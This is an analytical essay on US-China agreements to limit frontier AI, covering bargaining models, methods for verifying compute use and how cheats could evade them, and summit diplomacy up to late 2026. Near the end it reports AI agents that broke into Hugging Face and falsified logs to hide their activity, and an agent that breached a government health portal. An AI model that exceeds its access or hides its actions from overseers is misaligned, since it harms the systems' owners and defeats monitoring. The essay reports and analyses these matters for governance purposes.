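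Barnett, whose institute favours international limits on AI development, adds that some opportunities disappear for good. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. Governments can therefore control training much more easily than a finished model, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A few factories currently make nearly all advanced AI chips, so new ones are relatively easy to track. Barnett thinks a government that refuses inspections can still accept them later, but that algorithmic progress, which lets developers train dangerous models with fewer chips, is almost impossible to reverse.

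The case for waiting is strongest if monitoring is improving quickly. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds about a year to an agreement between unequal countries and determines whether near equals can have one. Better security and export controls might also give the leader more time to respond. Governments may also learn more about the danger, which could persuade a follower that now sees little reason to stop. But these gains have to outpace the follower's progress, and the measured gaps give a leader little reason to count on a much larger lead.

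The follower may be the one that wants to delay an agreement. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. A Chinese government that expected to catch up within a year would not accept terms based on today's gap. To get an early agreement, the American government would have to offer terms that reflected some of China's expected gains. Those terms would be hard to defend at home while American models were still clearly ahead.

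Countries can also sign an agreement early and pause later. The response window starts to shrink when the pause begins, so pausing too soon may use up the safest months before AI becomes very dangerous. In a slower version of Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses alone does best if it first waits almost 15 months. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. That pause would last 60 months, far longer than the 18.9 months for which cooperation is possible in Gan's main example, so it would need cheaper monitoring or other safeguards. Six years' notice would also give both countries time to prepare to cheat, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect.

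## Agreement designs that compensate the leader or limit disclosure

A leading state that rejects one agreement might sign another with different terms. Under the participation condition, a designer can increase the leader's share of the benefits, change its belief about the danger, or reduce its loss from disclosure. Better detection of cheating also helps, since a leader gains little from a promise that the follower can break in secret.

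In the earlier example, the unworried leader thinks that a race carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and an agreement 2%. It values a race at 76. An agreement that leaves it 80% of the benefits is worth 68.4 after a disclosure loss of 10, so it refuses. Any one of these changes would persuade it to sign:

| What changes | Original value | Value at which the leader signs |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's share | 0.80 | 0.88 |
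| The risk it sees in a race | 5% | 14.5% |
| Its loss from disclosure | 10 | 2.4 |

A larger share can compensate the leader only if the two states gain enough from an agreement to cover the leader's disclosure loss. If the follower is as unworried as the leader, the two states together expect 95 from a race and 98 from an agreement, so they have 3 to divide. That cannot make up for a disclosure loss of 10. Two frightened states would have 30 to divide, so compensation could work. When governments see little danger, designers have to reduce the disclosure loss itself.

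Agreement designs cannot limit disclosure simply by giving up checks. Even if disclosure cost it nothing, the unworried leader would refuse an agreement if it saw more than a 3% chance that the follower would cheat undetected and leave it with nothing. The frightened leader would accept a chance of up to one in three.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader compensates the follower with knowledge. The paper, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

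In the model, the leader starts one or more discoveries ahead of the other state. In each period, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. A state keeps the whole benefit of a discovery unless the other state also has it, in which case they split the benefit. Any advance at the frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

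Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing. The follower accepts because it receives a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research. The leader gains certainty that it will reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is trying out new technology.

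In one numerical example, a discovery yields 0.9 a period, research costs 1 a period, and a payoff next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now. A follower that catches up by one discovery gains 0.45 in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today. Research succeeds 40% of the time, so each period of it is worth about 3.4 to the follower, well above the cost of 1. The follower will therefore keep racing however far behind it is, unless the leader offers it something.

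Withholding a discovery is worth about 8.6 to the leader. A leader that could not lose the race would withhold it, even though a race would bring more accidents. A leader that might lose would be more careful, because winning rather than losing is worth 5 more per period forever, valued at nearly 100 at the moment someone wins.

| Initial gap, in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
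| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Shares | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Prefers to withhold | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect* because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The effect depends on high stakes. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the follower accepts at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. If ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a distant follower drops out without payment, and if they are worth too much, no gap allows a bargain.

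The bargain can hold without full monitoring. A follower that researches in secret cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. For some parameter values in the model, the follower does better by taking the leader's discoveries and saving the money it would have spent on research. If the follower cannot see the leader's progress, the leader can hand over one discovery at regular intervals. This arrangement may collapse through bad luck, because the follower cannot tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is cheating. Stafford and Trager still expect that real agreements would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

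Stafford and Trager also question how far Armstrong's warning about openness applies. The warning comes from a model in which rivals know exactly what they must do to overtake each other, and even the smallest lead wins everything. They think information about a rival's conduct is more likely to help as long as nobody knows what transformative AI requires, since a state can respond to cheating only if it has some chance of noticing it.

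The bargain reduces accidents during development but does not slow the leader, which still builds transformative AI. The model omits the risk that the finished system escapes its owner's control, so a government worried mainly about loss of control would gain much less than the model suggests. The follower must also accept second place permanently, with no promise about how the winner will treat it afterwards. Stafford and Trager concede that a total ban may be better for humanity for the most dangerous technologies.

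### Paying in money or access

Paying the follower money would expose none of the leader's methods, but Stafford and Trager find cases in which a bargain works if the leader shares knowledge and fails if it pays money. With ongoing payments, the gap keeps growing until the follower is so weak that the leader could stop paying without starting a serious race. The follower foresees this and plans to resume research before that point. The leader foresees that in turn and plans to stop paying sooner. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and continue its research. Ongoing payments can last if discoveries come slowly enough that the point where the leader could safely stop paying is far away.

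Many proposals for sharing the benefits of AI have a different purpose. A 2025 report by Claire Dennis and colleagues, also for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares sharing computing power, access to AI systems, and revenue from selling them, and focuses largely on helping poorer countries. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Either approach could win support for an agreement from countries outside the race, but neither gives the closest follower much reason to stop.

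Giving the follower access to a model through an online service reveals less than handing over the model, and the leader can cut off that access. The risk of being cut off gives the follower a reason to value the access less, since a country that closed its own laboratories in return for it would depend on the goodwill of the company or government running the service. The follower could also use the service to distil the leader's models, as American companies now accuse Chinese companies of doing.

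### The objection that sharing strengthens a rival

Critics of knowledge sharing can point to how much methods matter. RAND reports that the efficiency of language models tripled each year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a follower that received one-year-old methods instead of two-year-old ones could do about three times as much with the same chips.

Past joint ventures by American firms gave China's technology industry a significant boost, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI around the world. American companies also benefited from the design, so it is unclear from this case which country gained more.

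In the model, the bargain holds because the follower remains strong enough to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. A leader has no reason to make such a bargain if the follower is already too weak to threaten it, or if the leader wants the follower to become that weak.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb, including some that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building one within a decade, objected to a system that gave them nothing in return. The final 1968 text promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, and nine have them.

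The historian Dane Swango disputes this reading because the United States was not committed to helping the treaty's members when it signed, and it also shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. Security guarantees from allies gave many states a separate reason to do without the bomb. The effect of the assistance is also disputed. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that NPT members are less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the system built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

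AI is a harder case than nuclear technology because its useful and dangerous parts are less separate. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons use related knowledge, but inspectors can monitor the enrichment plants that could supply either. A more efficient training method helps developers build both medical models and forbidden ones, and it weakens any limit on computing power because they can do more with the same amount. Lessons from accidents and safe operating procedures would be better to trade, since they reduce the danger without adding much to a rival's strength.

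### Agreements that cover less

A narrow agreement requires less of the leader, so the leader needs less compensation. An agreement limited to incident warnings, for example, leaves the leader's share unchanged and sends no inspectors into its data centres. The unworried leader values each percentage-point reduction in risk at 0.8. If the warnings cut risk by one point, it should accept them as long as it loses less than 0.8 from what they reveal.

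Daley applies similar reasoning to advance notice of large training runs, which he calls a weaker bargain than a cap on capability. Both countries keep developing AI, but neither has to mount a burdensome emergency response to a surprise. He thinks the exchange is plausible if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if scrambling to respond would be worse than giving up secrecy.

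Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks when choosing subjects for joint safety research: the work may advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. Even safety research can carry such risks. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers was meant to make them behave better, but it also made them more useful. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research and shared protocols may be suitable areas.

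Nuclear history supports sharing simple safety technologies first. The United States could explain the first permissive action links to the Soviet Union without discussing the weapons they protected. Sharing more complex safety devices requires long contact between scientists, who have to pass on practical know-how without giving away designs. The United States withheld such help from China in the 1990s but gave it to Russia, whose laboratories had built working relationships with American ones.

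An evaluator has reason to hide its test questions, because a developer that sees them can train its AI model to pass. The developer also wants to hide the model from the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect both parties inadequately, especially the evaluator. Two governments could still agree on how long to test a model, what tools to give it and how to report the results, while each kept its own questions secret.

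These measures do not stop a race. Two countries with excellent tests may each find that their newest system is dangerous and release it anyway for fear of falling behind. A government can also fail to report an accident, and its rival may never learn of it. Narrow agreements are most useful for dangers that neither government wants or can turn to its advantage.

### Counting chips and reading power meters

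A limit on AI development needs stronger checks, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to all of them. Counting chips exposes comparatively little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) examines a method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. A *Summary* of the paper compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties. The inspectors learn how much computing power a country has and where it is, but not what the chips are working on.

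Governments could begin this without any new technology, but it would be difficult to prove that no other chips exist. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records. Governments may also refuse to include military data centres. He suggests that two states that distrust every other method could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would reveal almost nothing about anyone's work but would end all the commercial benefits of running AI models on those chips.

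A power meter can help show whether chips are training a model or serving customers. When thousands of chips train one model together, they work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls with each round of calculation. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used a meter outside the chips to detect training that an operator had hidden within ordinary use of AI models. Over a long run, the method caught most disguised training within a day, including cases where the operator tried to hide the rhythm in power use.

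A day is short compared with a response window of several months. But these were research tests, and a state with time and money might find better disguises. The meter also shows when a site is busy, which can help a rival work out a company's schedule even though the data, code and models stay hidden.

### Records that an operator cannot rewrite

Inspectors could learn more from records made as the computers run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the network cables of a data centre. For each piece of traffic, it stores the time and a *hash*, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from its hash, but changing even one character of the traffic would change the hash. If an inspector later asks about a certain minute, the operator has to produce the original traffic, and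 the inspector can use the hash to check that it is genuine.

An inspector can check a calculation by repeating it and comparing the results. A cheat used to be able to blame a mismatch on tiny rounding differences between chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an operator can report enough detail about how the chips ran for someone else to reproduce the output exactly, which makes the check a simple pass or fail.

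Random sampling limits how much an inspector sees. Suppose that 1% of a site's records conceal forbidden work. An inspector who checks 92 random records has a 60% chance of finding at least one that does, which was enough to deter the host in the earlier worked example. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. If a forbidden run took up 10% of the records, nine checks would give a 60% chance. These sample sizes would be enough even if the operator had millions of records, nearly all of which the inspector would never see.

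A cheat could respond by exaggerating how much computing its legitimate work needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how an operator could claim to have run a job more times than it did, or submit programs containing steps that the chips never carried out. The operator could then use the spare computing time for a secret project. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how much computing each job requires.

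*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* accepts that some hidden work may happen inside an isolated site and proposes a way to stop the results from leaving. All traffic passes through a device that records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted traffic. Like hashes, these commitments stop the operator from changing the traffic later. The inspector picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the measured inputs predicts them well. If a permitted model gives each actual word or word fragment a probability of 99%, each can carry about 0.0145 bits of hidden information. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would then take roughly 550 trillion words or fragments. The site also needs guards, because someone could still carry out a drive.

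*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes combining several of these methods in a system that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. Network taps collect the evidence. Under the paper's preferred plan, computers with no outside connection then examine random samples of it, and different types of machine repeat the work in case one has a backdoor. But the system covers only data centres that inspectors know about. When a reader of an earlier draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, raised this objection, the author agreed but called it more a political problem than a technical one.

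### Managed access and zero-knowledge proofs

If records raise suspicions, inspectors may need to visit. Under *managed access*, the host lets them in but controls what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. These rules are for surprise inspections. No treaty member had requested one by 2025, so the rules have had little testing under pressure.

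Under the Open Skies Treaty, as Bucknall and colleagues describe it, the host country can also examine the foreign aircraft before a flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. Covering sensitive equipment during an inspection works less well in a data centre, because the computers that hold a company's secrets are the same ones the inspectors need to check.

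The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds protection for whistleblowers. An employee who reports a hidden training run could give an inspector evidence that no meter would detect. But governments would find this disclosure the hardest to manage, because they cannot choose what the employee knows or reports.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would reveal the least. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything "beyond what the claim itself reveals" (*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, 2026). A company might prove that a training run used less computing power than the limit while keeping its data, code and model secret. The mathematics makes a false proof extremely hard to produce. However, the proof covers only the computing that the company includes in it, so it would not reveal a second, undeclared run.

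The main obstacle to these proofs is the extra computing they require. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which proving a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. Running a model of that size without a proof takes about a second or less, and frontier training involves vastly more calculation than a single run. The *System Overview* treats these proofs as a fallback, "if and when they mature".

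| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Maturity in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chip counts, with visits | Number and location of chips | What the chips are doing | Usable now, but weak against secret sites |
| Power meters | When a site is busy, and signs of training | Data, code and models | Research tests |
| Tamper-evident records | A few sampled records, or only whether they pass | All other records | Designs and research demonstrations |
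| Managed access | Whatever the host leaves uncovered | Covered equipment and closed rooms | In the chemical weapons treaty, untried for data centres |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That one statement is true | Everything behind the statement | Possible for smaller models, too slow for frontier training |

Researchers differ on how soon such tools could satisfy governments. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, says it is cautiously optimistic but would not expect industry alone to reach the level of secrecy that states demand in arms control. Companies build verification tools to reassure customers, who are seldom as determined to steal secrets as a rival intelligence agency. At *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 researchers and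 engineers discussed most of these methods, a sign that the field is growing but its tools are not yet finished.

### Filterability

Simple reports about chip use can together expose a company's training schedule. If an inspector asks every day whether more than half of a site's chips are training a model, a year of yes-or-no answers shows when each large training run started, how long it lasted and how much time passed before the next one.

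Daley proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*. It should be possible to separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore other information is not enough. The technical body running the inspections would have to say which kinds of attack it had prepared for, test how much information leaks when someone combines many answers with outside data, and delete records after a set time.

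Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measures and reduces leakage in six limited verification tasks. He does not think this work shows that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state, and he calls it a conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing could do so. Filtering what inspections disclose also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

Less frequent questions would leak less information, but they would also slow the detection of cheating. If the inspector in the example asked once every three months, a cheater could have almost three months before the next question. That might be acceptable at the start of a pause in Gan's model, when the response window is 12 months, but much less so after two years, when the window is under six months. A filter that suits the beginning of an agreement could be too strict later, so the two governments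 would have to decide in advance who could loosen it.

### What an institution can add

A standing institution might hold the information instead of a rival. Keohane's argument for such bodies drew on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer low prices, and owners of good cars then refuse to sell. Similarly, governments that cannot tell an honest partner from a cheat turn down useful agreements. Keohane claimed that institutions reduce this information asymmetry. They also link many agreements, so that a government caught cheating on one finds it harder to get others.

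The political scientist John Mearsheimer replied in 1994 that institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states and have little effect of their own. Keohane's claim is also harder to apply to AI because, although everyone gains from information that reassures them, the owner of a training method loses if it reaches a rival. An institution therefore helps the leader only if it can provide that reassurance without revealing the leader's training methods.

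In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal proposed that states match an institution's design to the kind of uncertainty they face. If they are unsure what others are doing, they should give more work to a central body that can collect information. If they are unsure how the world will change, they should make the rules flexible and let individual members keep more control. If they are unsure what others want, they should restrict membership to states willing to prove their good faith.

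AI involves all of these uncertainties, and the remedies conflict. A strong central body would see the secrets that a leading state most wants to protect. Flexible rules can be updated as algorithms improve, but they give a leader more ways to escape a limit once it has pulled ahead. Individual control lets either government veto an inspection. These conjectures describe what states tend to do and don't establish which combination of remedies would work for AI.

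Daley's design centres on a technical secretariat run jointly by both countries. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and data centre operators to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The governments would agree beforehand what counts as a serious violation and how to respond, for instance by tightening inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. A rival government would receive the secretariat's conclusion, ideally without the records behind it.

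Such a body could still leak. Its staff would come from the countries concerned, and a government may use its place on an inspection team to spy, as the CIA did when it infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. The secretariat must also work fast, because a warning about a forbidden training run comes too late if the company has already copied the finished model.

Daley wants technical cooperation to begin before governments commit to positions. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he recommends short rounds of joint or parallel tests to find out what each verification tool detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. A panel that both governments trust would review any doubts. This could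 stop opponents from inventing a new technical objection whenever agreement was near, but it would not persuade anyone who simply opposed a treaty.

### Agreements that wait for a danger signal

An agreement could also impose limits only once AI reached a stated level of danger. In 2024, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaigning organisation, proposed a treaty under which members would halt unsafe training once AI came close to escaping human control. This design suits governments that disagree about the danger, because those that expect AI to remain safe will think the limits are unlikely to apply, while those that expect trouble will value having them ready.

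The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a leader does not know whether AI is dangerous, with a risk of 40% under a race and 10% under an agreement, or fairly safe, with risks of 5% and 2%. Compared with racing, an agreement that keeps the leader's share at 0.8 and costs it 10 in disclosure leaves it 14 better off in the dangerous case and 7.6 worse off in the safe one. The leader will sign an agreement that takes effect immediately only if it thinks the dangerous case is more than about 35% likely.

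An agreement that applied only in the dangerous case would avoid the loss of 7.6. If keeping it ready imposed a loss of 1, the leader would sign at any chance of danger above about 7%. Real tests for danger are imperfect. If they detected 80% of dangerous cases and raised a false alarm in 10% of safe ones, the threshold would rise to about 15%, still less than half of 35%.

Earlier arms control agreements have used conditions of this kind. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but allowed 16-inch guns if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. Everyone could see whether Japan had agreed, but the danger of an AI system is far harder to observe, and the leader has most of the evidence about its own models. The leader could delay a test or choose an easy one. A follower with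 the power to declare an emergency might use it to stop the leader whether or not the danger was real.

The leader would also be most tempted to break the treaty when the signal came, because it might then be close to a decisive advantage. Stafford and Trager's bargain ends similarly, with the leader never sharing its last discovery. A dormant treaty would be stronger if its inspectors, records and penalties were in place before the signal.

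*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends that governments build an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Baker thinks that with this preparation, and with affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

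Under Barnett's plan in *The Closing Window*, governments would need to be ready to move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, send new chips only there, ban training above a set amount of computing power, and restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade. People could still use existing models. Barnett expects that keeping this option open would require fairly little today.

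Keeping the option open may require more disclosure over time. If developers learn to train a dangerous model across many small sites, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored sites, monitor smaller ones, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. To enforce limits on research, they might track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Each measure would make violations easier to catch, but a leading state would probably see interviews with its best researchers as a much greater loss than a count of its chips.

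A treaty that takes effect on a signal also needs a rule for when it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it unclear which conditions should determine when governments relax their limits, and surveys existing agreements for guidance. A fixed date is easy to check, but it may arrive before anyone has made AI safer. Requiring proof of safety addresses the safety concern directly, but either government could keep the limits in force by disputing the proof. A leader that feared this would treat a temporary pause as a permanent loss of its lead, and might refuse to sign even if it accepted the other terms.

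## What governments have accepted and refused in AI diplomacy

Governments have negotiated about advanced AI since 2023, so there is now a record to compare with the theory. If information rents drive resistance, a leading state would accept incident warnings, which reveal little, but refuse limits and intrusive inspections. It would resist less as its lead shrank, because it would have less to protect. A follower would favour shared technology and equal access.

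A government's choice supports one explanation over another only if the two make different predictions about it. Suppose an observer thinks American resistance is equally likely to come from information rents or from an ideological dislike of international rules. Both explanations predict that the United States will refuse a cap on AI capability, so the observer can't use that refusal to choose between them. A refusal to sign a statement of principles that doesn't require disclosing secrets is more informative. If that refusal has an 80% chance under the ideological explanation and a 20% chance under information rents, the observer who sees it should consider ideology four times as likely as information rents.

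### Four summits

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits. On the second day, a smaller group that included the United States but not China agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

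In Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon or by evading human control. The United States signed the statement, while Chinese officials attended but did not sign. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did join 15 other companies in a separate set of voluntary safety commitments.

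China and the United States reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and he warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

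A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, still told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

| Summit | Main subject of the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic risks | Signed | Signed |
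| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open and inclusive AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and shared benefits | Signed | Signed |

None of these texts required a state to disclose how its companies build AI. Information rents therefore do not easily explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris. It had signed the Seoul statement, which came closer to the sensitive subject of dangerous capabilities, but rejected the milder Paris text nine months later, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. Britain, which had no lead to protect, also refused.

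### The United Nations and China's proposals

In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions on AI by consensus. The American resolution promoted safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one promoted help for developing countries that want to build their own AI skills and infrastructure. Each government supported the other's resolution.

American support did not last. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's experts, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel only reviews existing research and cannot inspect anything, so a government concerned only about its secrets would have had little reason to oppose it.

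The Trump administration has supported verification in at least one field, biological weapons. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a system would expose biological laboratories to scrutiny rather than American AI companies.

In October 2023 Chinese President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies and export restrictions and supports risk testing and human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

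A country trying to reduce a rival's lead in AI would make proposals like China's, since equal access to chips and technology would help Chinese companies most. But the proposals also win China support abroad. Chatham House, a British research institute, observes that many developing countries care more about access to computing power and training data than about writing their own rules. China might therefore find it useful to champion equal access even if it had no technological gap to close. It has not offered in any of these proposals to open its own laboratories to foreign inspectors.

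Chatham House doubts that the United Nations could enforce limits even if its members wanted them. The UN cannot override powerful members on technology, has too little technical staff, and tends to settle for wording that every government can accept.

### From Geneva to the September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides published no joint result. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

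Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials think such talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. On that view, the leading country gains information from talks as well as giving some away, which makes them more attractive to it than a pure concession would be. The Chinese government presumably hopes to learn something too.

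When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence" Dialogue about risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue is not limited to systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese statement also mentioned the channel and the November dialogue but gave few details, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

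Trump had set low expectations before the visit. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes him as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi spoke more about the need to keep the technology under human control.

Several incidents had made a warning channel look useful. VOA cites a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia also said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a similar agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might mistake it for an American attack unless US officials told them otherwise.

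A government can use a channel to warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful report of an AI system's escape would describe what the system did and how it got out, which would reveal some of its capabilities.

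### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory talks, explained the American plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge. He repeated the promise of a direct channel for serious incidents and warned against illusions about their differences.

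An exchange on testing can reveal more than an incident warning, including which dangers a government looks for and how well it can find them. Officials could still keep the exchange general and withhold their test questions and results.

Six days after the speech, while the US government was offering to talk about safety, its Commerce Department tightened the controls that protect the American lead by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

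Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for stronger communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. That sentence does not mention military decisions.

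The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) places Bessent's words beside the Chinese account, and only the general idea of human control appears in both.

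Bessent may have described a real conversation that Chinese officials chose not to publish, or he may have stretched a general remark by Xi. Either way, the understanding is weaker than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons but was put in writing by both governments. The United States and China also did not endorse a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI weapons, which 35 of 85 countries endorsed at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

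Trump also claimed at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

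By early December there was little sign of follow-up. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The presidents were due to meet again within days at the G20 summit in Miami.

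### What the two governments have not agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the capability of AI systems, the size of training runs or the number of chips. They have no arrangement to declare or inspect data centres, and no penalties for breaking a promise about AI.

Even the incident channel lacks published rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that stayed silent about a dangerous accident would therefore not clearly have broken its commitments.

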